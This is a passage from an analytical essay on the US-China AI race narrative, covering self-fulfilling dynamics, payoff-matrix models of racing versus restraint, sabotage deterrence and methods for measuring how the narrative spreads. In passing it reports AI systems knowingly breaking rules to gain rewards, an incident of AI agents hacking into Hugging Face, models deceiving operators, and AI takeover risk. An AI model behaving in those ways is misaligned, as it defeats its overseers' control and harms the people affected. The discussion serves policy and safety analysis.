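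Whether people gain from the race story is also a poor guide to whether they believe it. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and a speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* says that some people on both sides do see it as a race. Many people who tell the story have no product to sell. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points to a May 2025 Senate hearing where Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. President Biden had said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Politicians can also gain from such talk. Sacks calls it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

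In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian offers anxiety as an alternative to self-interest in explaining the race narrative. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead over China how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks people who fear losing latch on to anything that seems to confirm the fear, such as by treating a Chinese ambition as an achievement or one impressive factory as typical of the country. If Qian is right, exposing the lobbyists would do little to weaken the narrative, because frightened people would keep finding evidence for it.

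Dario Amodei's case shows how hard it is to separate belief from self-interest. He now wants companies to slow the development of frontier AI, which would be odd if he invoked China only to escape regulation. But he also says that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. This supports the export controls that his company has long favoured. Since his belief and his interest support the same policy, readers cannot tell from his statements alone which came first.

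### How the story could make itself true

A self-fulfilling narrative makes itself true by changing the behaviour of those who believe it. In this case, American officials would decide that China was racing to superintelligence. They would then restrict its access to chips, drop safety rules that might slow their own companies, and announce that they meant to win. Chinese leaders, who may have had other plans for AI, would see a rival seeking a permanent lead and start a crash programme of their own, making the Americans' belief true. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

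Verity Harding, who directs Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project, adds that a race without an agreed finish line is especially hard to leave. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Harding sums up the rules of such a race as "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

The story could also work by weakening people in each country who would rather cooperate. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. Similarly, in Washington in 2026, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials over a panel he held on AI risk with two Chinese scientists.

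These are anecdotes, and the critics have a harder problem. They say that China is still not racing to superintelligence, after nine years of Americans saying that it is. If so, the race story has not yet become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The critics can answer that the superintelligence version of the story reached officials only after ChatGPT, and that a government needs time to redirect an industry. But years of race talk had not ruled out diplomacy either. Liu and Widder note that Trump and Xi Jinping expected to continue a dialogue on AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026.

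Even a Chinese crash programme would not prove the critics right, because China might be reacting to chip export controls rather than to American speeches. The self-fulfilling argument would then depend on whether the United States would have imposed those controls without the race narrative. If it would have, for example out of ordinary concern about China's army, then the narrative did not cause the programme.

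## The case that racing defeats itself even when the rivalry is real

If Chinese leaders were always going to race, American speeches did not start the race. The third camp in this debate can accept that, and even accept that the winner would dominate the loser, and still argue against racing.

### Turning the argument for racing against itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes two assumptions from the people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The race narrative already depends on the first, and without the second a government would have no reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect a race to bring war, loss of control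 and tyranny at home, but they don't argue that the assumptions are true.

Racing risks war because governments want to survive. A government that sees its rival close to cancelling its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with hackers or with conventional missiles aimed at data centres. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack and find a problem with each. China might not have recognised what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race. Washington might hide the project, but data centres, power use and supply chains are hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it expects to win, but it would expect that only in a very close race, which would leave the United States no spare months for safety work.

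A US race to build superintelligence backfires whether or not Chinese spying succeeds. If Chinese agents can steal the work, American taxpayers are paying for China's superintelligence, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues also count war among the three risks of a race, but they are less sure that anyone would start a war deliberately. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues also describe how a race could lead to war by accident. Armed forces might let machines make more decisions, possibly even the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A country might also enter a crisis too confident because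 it didn't know that hackers had compromised its defences.

Another of their risks is losing the race, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. The last is that people lose control of the technology altogether. They point out that some current AI systems knowingly break rules to earn the rewards they were trained to seek, and cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This evidence shows how imperfect control is today, though it can't establish what a superintelligence would do.

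Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make loss of control both more likely and worse, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. An AI system able to defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its builders if it escaped their control. The system would also have to pull ahead of every other system very quickly, because rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. Fast progress leaves researchers little time to develop controls, and a race tempts them to skip the controls they already have.

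Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could end American democracy. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China. Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm the leaders of his proposed project, but that would be a weak safeguard if those leaders could soon ignore the Senate.

This argument is most damaging to those who believe AI will bring a decisive advantage. A hawk who expects only ordinary military gains can reject that assumption and still favor competing with China. Katzke and Futerman allow for this position, since they say America can try to keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence.

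### Why a lead may not buy safety

People who want to race often reply that researchers can solve the alignment problem on the way. *Against racing to AGI* lists five kinds of catastrophe and argues that alignment would prevent only one, a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own. People could still misuse an obedient system, or start a war to stop a rival from getting one. Rapid change could cause one disruption after another until society could no longer cope. Or people might gradually hand over power to AI systems that each did as they were told. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and new institutions, and legislatures can't speed up to match the pace of AI.

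Much safety research is also useless if developers can't stop. A laboratory might discover in testing that its next model deceives its operators, but the discovery helps only if the laboratory can delay the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before it is replaced. Better models may speed up safety research, as supporters of racing point out, but in a close race developers will be tempted to use them to develop the next model instead.

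Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would dominate. Very advanced AI might defeat a country that had only today's systems, but probably not one that was a step behind. Getting far enough ahead would require secrecy, and they rate AI companies' security at two or three out of five, where five would stop the best-resourced foreign spies. An intelligence explosion might open a bigger gap, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result.

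Governments often race by dropping rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that it makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down, and the country is safer as a result, and disputes all three claims.

As evidence that a lead may not last, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. The figures come from a 2025 report, but the Asia Society's later estimate of the gap suggests much the same conclusion. A country that scraps a safety rule to gain a lead of a few months may soon lose that lead and still be without the rule. This argument won't persuade anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, in which even a short lead could be decisive.

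Abiri also claims that good regulation often helps innovation, partly by analogy with environmental law. But one of the reviews Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which is better evidence that regulation does little economic harm than that it helps innovation. The argument about safety is stronger. If a government stops requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, it makes bioterrorism easier, even if the country is ahead of China.

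### Sabotage as an alternative to racing

Two months after Alexandr Wang urged Trump in a newspaper advertisement to win the "AI War", he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which warns against trying to win it outright. The paper argues that a bid for AI dominance threatens every other state whether it succeeds or fails, because the builders would either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and have their rivals at their mercy. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, by secretly degrading the training of its models or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres.

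"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation. On this view, a Manhattan Project for AGI would be a mistake because it would invite sabotage. To keep the threats stable, the paper suggests that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what goes on inside. It still supports US competition with rivals, for example by making advanced chips domestically and adopting AI weapons, but opposes a dash for a monopoly.

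Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence is worth studying but doubt that it would last. Missiles can destroy data centres, but better algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, and missiles can't destroy an algorithm. If companies learn to keep out hackers, missiles may be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at the wrong building. They add that MAIM works only if the leaders on both sides already believe in it, because a president who has never heard of the threat, or thinks it is a bluff, won't be deterred.

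### A worked example

A simple game shows where believers and critics disagree. Two states each choose to race or to show restraint. If both show restraint, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. *Against racing to AGI* uses these payoffs at one stage of its argument, and warns readers to rely only on their order.

| One state's payoff | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
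|---|---|---|
| It shows restraint | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and many people have it in mind when they say nobody can stop the AI race.

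Now suppose that any race, whether one state runs or both do, has a probability *p* of ending in a disaster worth −10 to each of them. A state that races alone can expect

4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*.

That is less than 3 when *p* is above 1/14, or about 7%. Above that level, a state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too.

At *p* = 0.2, the payoffs become:

- for a state that races alone, 4 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = 1.2
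- for its restrained rival, 0 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = −2
- for each state if both race, 1 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.2

If both states show restraint, each still gets 3. But a state whose rival is racing should race too, since it gets −1.2 by racing and −2 by holding back. The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where neither does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

What a state should do depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is *q*, restraint pays when

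3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) > 1.2*q* − 1.2(1 − *q*).

This simplifies to 2.6*q* > 0.8, so *q* has to be above about 31%. The required confidence falls as the danger grows. With a 10% chance of disaster, a state should hold back only if it is at least 69% sure its rival will too, but with a 50% chance, it needs to be only 8% sure.

A narrative can therefore change the decision by changing beliefs about either how dangerous a race would be or what the rival is likely to do. People who use the race narrative mostly target the second belief, by insisting that China will race regardless. A counter-frame that addresses only one of these beliefs may have little effect. Proof of Chinese restraint won't change the mind of someone who puts the danger at 2%, because that person should race even if China is certain to hold back. If someone puts the danger at 20% but is sure that China will race, they should race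 too, and frightening them a little more may achieve nothing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the game differently. Because they doubt that the winner would dominate, they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so a cautious government would still race. Their stronger argument is that the rival's conduct isn't fixed, because a state that races convinces its rival that restraint is hopeless. They also note that extinction may be much worse than their table allows, which is the possibility the −10 represents.

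### RAND's version

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a similar model for RAND. The first country to get AGI receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country hurries, the careful one has a chance *x*, less than one half, of getting there first. Hurrying by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*. Against a careful rival, a country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by hurrying, before subtracting *c*. If this gain is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, mutual caution is stable.

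Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a one in four chance of beating a hasty one. Hurrying then raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.25, which is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2, so both countries can stay careful if the expected shared harm from hurrying is more than 2. Despite its title, the paper shows only what one would have to believe for the AI race to be a prisoner's dilemma.

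In RAND's model, somebody always builds AGI, and the careful option is to build it at a normal pace, so the model is a better guide to safety rules than to a ban. Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with AGI possibly arriving in any of them. Cooperation is easier if AGI is probably a long way off, provided that careful development earns more in the meantime. Believing that AGI is about to arrive, as many hawks and many safety researchers do, can therefore make cooperation harder. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to such a model could create conditions for cooperation.

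### What if the danger is small?

If a race has only a 3% chance of ending in disaster, the worked example is still a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can measure the true risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume 15%, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But those are opinions about advanced AI in general, not about the danger that racing adds. The difference matters if careful development is also risky. In the worked example, if mutual restraint carried a 5% risk of disaster, racing would have to raise the risk to about 12% before restraint became the better choice.

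The case for restraint also depends on how bad the disaster would be. Suppose two evenly matched states are competing for a winner-takes-all prize, there is little doubt that superintelligence can be built, and the risk of disaster is 15%. Under the formulas in Roussel and colleagues' paper, mutual restraint becomes stable once disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about nine times, a state should hold back even if its rival races, partly because a careful state in the model still has some chance of winning safely. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would presumably put the ratio above nine.

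Roussel and colleagues nevertheless say that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", though they expect it to grow as governments become more worried. Their evidence for that trend is weaker than their model. For example, they cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump later revoked. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

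### Could anyone check?

Restraint also requires a way to know whether the other side is keeping its word. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails here. A country can own a bomb without using it, but in the safety researchers' own view, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so the side that was cheated would never get to retaliate.

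Katzke and Futerman answer that cheating would be hard to hide. They draw on arms control research, which finds that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing other military secrets. Inspections of ordinary AI can't do both, because its civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is widespread. Inspections of a superintelligence project might, because it would need the very largest data centres and no economy would depend on it yet. Katzke and Futerman admit that this could change if developers learn to train such a system across many small sites or with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect widely available hardware to be enough in the long run, so inspections may only delay the problem. The failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, is also a discouraging precedent.

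Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect, because both sides have so much to gain from avoiding a race. But they assume that falling under a rival's control is as bad as anything that can happen to a state, which makes being cheated very harmful. In the worked example with a 20% chance of disaster, if the loser's payoff were −5 rather than 0 and nothing else changed, a state would have to be about 73% sure that its rival would comply, instead of 31%. Warnings of permanent Chinese domination can therefore undermine support for an agreement even among people who are frightened of AI.

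### What if the rival sees it differently?

In RAND's model, both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, but real governments may disagree. Suppose America puts the chance of disaster at 20% and China puts it at 5%. China then expects a payoff of 3.3 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races. An American government that knows this should race too, even though it expects a bad result. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation has to rest on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows them and knows that the other does. A counter-message that persuades only the American government may therefore not be enough.

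A rival that is behind may be harder to persuade to pause. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation in which the leader is frightened enough to pause but the laggard keeps racing, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of America's lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

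Restraint can still make sense against a rival who is certain to race, if a second racer adds enough danger. The worked example assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer instead raised the chance of disaster from 20% to more than about 27%, the second state would do better to stay out. Such an increase is plausible if each state cuts corners because the other is close, but nobody knows the real numbers.

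Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state that holds back can still use diplomacy or deterrence to change its rival's mind. Governments could also prepare without settling what to do in that case. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States aim first to avoid a strategic disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It would do this by making AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

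## How researchers measure the spread of a narrative

A narrative can change government policy only if it reaches policymakers. Critics of the race narrative say it has taken over Washington, whereas Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that Washington had barely noticed the race. Quotations can support either view, so researchers have also counted phrases in news articles, compared the timing of messages from different groups, read government strategies line by line, and tried to reconstruct how officials reached particular decisions.

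### Counting frames in the news

CSET, the Washington research centre with links to the 2022 export controls, has published two counts. For *Mainframes* (2020), its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. They looked for a "competition" frame, which presents AI development as a race between two or more actors, and recorded whether each article used it to call for change, explain the state of the world, or criticise the frame itself. Most articles that used the frame did so to explain, though the share of the other two purposes grew. The Americans most often associated with calls for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

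In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched much more widely, through 7.9 million LexisNexis articles from 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI, then used a computer to look for "AI" within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle", "rivalry" or "competition". They used other keyword rules to identify three more frames: Killer Robots (autonomous weapons), World Without Work (AI replacing human labour) and Economic Gold Rush (AI making the world rich).

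In 2020 the Competition frame appeared 728 times, and the other three frames together 734 times. But the Competition frame appeared in only 1.3% of that year's AI articles, close to its average for the whole period. The 2020 count was high mainly because the database held many more AI articles from that year. More than 95% of AI articles used none of the four frames, often because they were plain financial reporting.

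The results look different by type of outlet. This table groups some of the heaviest users of the frames:

| Outlets | Competition | Economic Gold Rush | World Without Work | Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb, Business Wire) | 509 | 301 | 78 | 36 |
| Business press (Forbes, Seeking Alpha, Morningstar, TheStreet.com, Investor's Business Daily) | 523 | 291 | 229 | 63 |
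| General news (The New York Times, CNN, CNN International, Fox News) | 265 | 31 | 215 | 191 |

Press-release services supplied about 30% of all Competition matches. Companies write press releases, so many of these matches were presumably about beating other companies. CSET's definition includes them because it covers any race between two or more actors, but this makes the count a poor measure of the narrative about the United States and China. At The New York Times, Killer Robots (121 uses) was more common than Competition (105).

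The frame's share peaked in 2015 in both studies. This gives little support to Imbrie and colleagues' suggestion that harder talk among foreign policy specialists between 2012 and 2015 may have spread to general audiences, because the share should then have peaked later in the wider set of outlets. China's plan can't explain either peak, because China didn't publish it until 2017.

The database also lacks The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, and its coverage changes from year to year, so CSET advises caution in generalising from the results.

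### Correcting a count

A keyword rule catches some articles that don't use the race frame, such as a report on a student AI competition, and misses others that describe a race without using the keywords. Researchers can estimate how often each error occurs by reading samples by hand.

Suppose a database holds 10,000 articles about AI and 1,500 of them match the rule, so the raw share is 15%. Readers check a sample of the matches and find that 75% use the frame, which implies 1,125 articles. They also check a sample of the 8,500 articles that didn't match and find that 3% use the frame, which adds 255. The corrected total is 1,380 articles, or 13.8%.

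The two mistakes nearly cancel out here, but they may not every year. Suppose that 2,000 out of 10,000 articles match the next year, but only 60% of the matches are correct, because companies have started advertising AI that beats the competition. If 3% of the unmatched articles contain the narrative, as before, the corrected total is 1,200 plus 240 articles, or 14.4% of the 10,000. The raw share has jumped from 15% to 20%, while the real share has hardly moved. Researchers plotting a trend therefore have to repeat the hand check for each period.

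Missed articles matter most when a frame is rare. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 AI articles and found that their rules had missed six, or 2.4%. About 122,000 articles matched none of the rules, and 2.4% of those is about 2,900, nearly as many as the 3,207 that did match. Because the sample was small, the true number of missed articles could plausibly be from about 1,000 to 6,000. The study gives no error rate for the matches, so nobody can calculate a corrected share from it.

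### Who speaks first

A count shows how common a frame is, but not who picked it up from whom. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tried to find out by comparing 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of the 115th and 116th Congresses, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff used keywords to identify three frames: AI's role in innovation, its ethics, and competition with China and other rivals.

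One of Schiff's methods was vector autoregression, a set of forecasting equations with one equation for each group. In a version with two groups and a one-week delay, the equation for Congress would be:

Congress this week = *a* + *b* × (Congress last week) + *d* × (public last week) + error

If *d* is clearly different from zero, the public's tweets help to predict what Congress will tweet next, even after accounting for Congress's own earlier tweets. A second equation tests whether Congress's tweets help to predict the public's. Schiff's version had three groups and looked back two weeks. The method shows which tweets came first, which is evidence about causes but not proof, because something else could cause both. Rain, for example, leads people to open umbrellas before it forms puddles.

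Schiff found that the public led Congress on AI in general. The public's earlier messages accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's AI tweets, while Congress had almost no effect on the public. In a simpler model that compared two groups at a time, a typical increase in public tweets (one standard deviation) went with 22% more AI tweets from Congress that week, and the figure for the innovation frame was 20%.

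For the competition frame, it was under 4% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The New York Times was no better a predictor of Congress's use of the frame. Yet the frame's share of Congress's AI tweets rose from almost nothing to about a quarter over the three years. Schiff suggests that legislators may have been listening to military and geopolitical experts instead. That would fit what is known about the commissions, advisers and lobbyists who brought the race narrative to Washington, but the study didn't measure their influence.

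The data on competition are also limited, because members of Congress sent only 187 tweets with that frame in three years, or about one a week. Even a real public influence might have gone undetected. The positive findings also call for caution, because the effects shrank and were no longer significant when Schiff's simpler models used only earlier weeks to predict Congress's tweets. Much of the apparent influence therefore happened within a single week, when the public and Congress could both have been reacting to the same news.

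Schiff checked the keywords by hand on 1,000 tweets from Congress and 1,000 from the public. In Congress's tweets, 98% of the competition matches were correct, but the keywords found only 79% of the real uses. Correcting for both errors raises the congressional count from 187 to about 232. In the public's tweets, the errors slightly inflate the count. The same keywords can therefore distort a comparison between two groups, even when they work fairly well for each.

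The choice of rule can affect the measured share of articles far more than the rule's errors do. Schiff counted an article as using the competition frame if it contained any one of a list of words, including "China", "compete", "advantage" and "weapon". Under that rule, 69% of The New York Times's AI articles used the frame. Under CSET's 20-character rule, over a longer period, the share at the same newspaper was roughly 3%. Long articles usually contain at least one word from a long list, and Schiff checked only tweets by hand. Neither percentage means much by itself, though a change over time under the same rule might.

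A frame's rank also depends on which other frames the researchers include. Competition ranked first among the four frames CSET compared, which didn't include ethics. Schiff compared three frames, including ethics, and competition was the least common in tweets by both the public and Congress. By the end of 2019, about half of Congress's tweets about AI raised ethical issues.

Anthis and colleagues used software to find groups of related words, then labelled each group based on the words closest to its centre. Because they did not choose the frames in advance, this method can reveal frames that nobody thought to search for. But the labels still depend on judgement, and people who promote a race tend to use the same words as people who deplore one.

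### Reading strategy documents closely

Two governments can both write about "competition" and mean different things. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compares the stories behind the words in 81 official US, Chinese and European Union documents from 2016 to mid-2023. It breaks each story down into a setting, protagonists and a plot.

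The American story is competitive and often confrontational. In it, the United States is a leader under challenge, China is the main threat, and the goal is to win the race or at least not lose it. The Chinese story is also competitive, but Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found that it emphasizes economic and social change more than military uses. In it, China has to catch up with the United States and then overtake it. The EU wants to be one leader among several and to be known for trustworthy AI.

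They also found that the documents describe several contests rather than a single race, which a keyword count would probably not have shown. Competition over chips, data and computing carries the greatest risk of confrontation, while research connects the rivals.

For an earlier pilot study, reported in *Narratives of Tech Wars*, Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023) all read the same few texts, compared notes and revised their list of codes twice. To code the setting, for example, coders decided whether a document presented the world as confrontational, competitive or cooperative. The pilot's 15 Chinese documents contained all three portrayals. These documents almost never named the United States, so the coders also counted phrases such as "major developed countries" when the context seemed to point to it. The researchers interviewed experts to check their findings and fill gaps.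 An interview with the AI policy researcher Huw Roberts supports a passage about the role China expects its scholars to play in drafting international AI rules.

Measuring a narrative's spread requires a lot of judgement, and the same researchers have changed their emphasis. In 2023 they called the "AI arms race" a misnomer and thought that governments were starting to talk about AI in more down-to-earth terms. In their 2026 article, they say the results reinforce expectations of an intensifying "AI race" between the United States and China. The two conclusions are compatible, because countries can compete over AI without being in an arms race. But the pilot reported detailed results only for China, so some of the change may come from adding the American documents.

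Official strategies also show only what governments want people to read. The problem is worse for China, which has no open hearings or public comment files. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from its public messages and successive revisions of its rules.

*How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) claims that diverging national narratives produce clashing policies. Comparing documents can show that a country's narrative matches its policy, but not which came first. Officials may well write the narrative to explain a policy they have already chosen.

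### Tracing a single decision

Researchers use process tracing to try to establish which came first. They test a causal claim about one case by looking for the steps that should link the cause to the outcome. Political scientists commonly distinguish four tests, based on how much finding a piece of evidence would support the claim and how much not finding it would weaken the claim.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that the race narrative caused Congress to pass a certain law. If the law's supporters talked about a race during the debate, that would be a straw in the wind, since they might have done so anyway. In a hoop test, the researcher looks for something that would almost certainly be true if the claim were, such as the law's drafters having heard the narrative before they started writing. A smoking gun would be a memo in which a key legislator says the race argument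 changed their mind. A doubly decisive test might use a complete record of the negotiations, which would show either that the law passed because of the argument or that the argument made no difference.

With some invented probabilities, the researcher's belief would change like this:

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the narrative mattered | Chance if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
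|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 51% | 8% |
| Smoking gun | 10% | 0.5% | 93% | 38% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 97% | 3% |

The lack of a memo showing that the race narrative influenced a policy barely weakens the claim that it did, because few people write such things down. But if the drafters had never come across the narrative, the claim would almost certainly be false.

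Boine's essay proposes a chain of events that a researcher could test in this way. It runs from AlphaGo's victories to China's 2017 plan, then to American talk of a new cold war, the national AI commission, and finally the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, with its $52 billion in subsidies for chip-making.

The first link passes a hoop test because AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 16 months before the plan appeared. The match against Ke Jie is a less likely cause because it took place only two months before the plan, and Lambach and colleagues quote a 2016 Chinese government document that had already set a goal of international parity by 2018.

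The timing of the last link also fits, because the commission reported in March 2021. But Boine also quotes the commission's argument for the subsidies, that dependence on imported chips, particularly from Taiwan, exposed the United States to "adverse foreign government action, natural disaster, and other events". A legislator could therefore support the subsidies out of concern about an earthquake in Taiwan, without believing in an AI race. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would look for chip subsidy proposals that predate the commission's report, and for records from legislators or their staff of what persuaded them. Boine presents neither, so the chain is plausible but untested.

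Process tracing depends on files that governments may keep secret for decades, and on interviews with people who may exaggerate their own part in events. Even a well-supported finding about one law provides little evidence about another.

### Hearings, lobbying records and public comments

Schiff's data end in 2019, CSET's in 2020, and the strategy documents in mid-2023. No published series seems to track the race narrative from then until now. The gap covers most of the period since ChatGPT's release, in which AGI became the goal of the race, so the best measurements describe an older version of the narrative.

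In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied how politicians discuss AI and work, using a language model to help analyse more than 1.5 million speeches given in 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They found that 55% of the responses politicians proposed involved promoting or investing in AI, while 22% involved regulating or restricting it. Researchers could use the same method to study the race narrative, but they would need different categories. The existing scheme counts "competitiveness" as an opportunity, alongside better jobs and productivity, so a speech about beating China could get the same code as one about AI helping nurses.

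*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a current measure of policy submissions, though it examines evidence rather than rhetoric. It covers the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study sorts sources into research, legal material, government documents and websites, so it can't show how often commenters cited an influential essay such as *Situational Awareness*.

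Tran and colleagues also report how well their language models did. When one model extracted sentences that cited a source, 82% of its extractions were correct, and it found 90% of the sentences that human readers had marked. It found only 65% of authors' affiliations. A newer model then classified the sources that simpler rules couldn't place. It was confident about only half of them, and the researchers coded the rest by hand. Of the 623 confident answers they checked, 620 were right. That high accuracy applies to the easier half of the cases, so reporting it alone would overstate how well the model did.

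Lobbying records are of limited use for tracking a narrative. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US (2026)* uses them to find each company's lobbying spending and number of lobbyists, but neither figure shows whether a lobbyist mentioned China. Companies also don't have to register if they spend less than $16,000 a quarter on their own lobbying, or $3,500 on an outside firm.

Recent work on hearings relies on close reading. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI (2026)* analyses the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 and finds an "AI nationalism" that ties the technology to American business, innovation and democracy. It argues that this way of talking shuts out criticism. That may be true, but a transcript can't show which criticisms a senator would otherwise have made. "When the Chips Are Down" also uses close reading to trace who invoked China, but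 it doesn't count race talk by year across all hearings.

### Why frequency is not influence

Even a perfect count would include people who mention a race to deny that there is one. CSET cites a 2019 article in Foreign Policy titled "Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race", which its 20-character rule would presumably count as the Competition frame. *Mainframes* dealt with this by coding criticism separately. *Contending Frames* covered far more articles but didn't report the purpose of each use. Counts of the phrase "Manhattan Project" have a similar problem because they combine calls for a crash programme to build AGI with proposals for Army engineers to help build data centres.

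Officials also repeat arguments that didn't persuade them. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court. A direct citation is therefore weak evidence of influence, and a shared phrase is even weaker evidence. To learn whether a phrase changes anyone's mind, researchers need survey experiments, which compare randomly assigned groups who read different texts.

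A frame can also be influential without appearing in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* quotes a press column whose writers recall private conversations with senior Biden officials. According to the column, the officials talked about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but every conversation came back to keeping China from winning. Recollections of what unnamed people said are weak evidence by themselves. If the column is right, though, counting frames in the administration's speeches would have underestimated how much the race mattered to the people giving them.

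## Whether the race narrative changes policy or only justifies it

American governments have done much of what advocates of the race narrative recommend. They have restricted chip sales to China, revoked an order on AI safety and launched a research programme that they compare to the Manhattan Project. These actions don't prove that the narrative changed policy, though both its critics and its supporters can treat them as proof. Officials might have acted to please donors, help the economy or hold back China's army, and then cited a race because it was a good justification.

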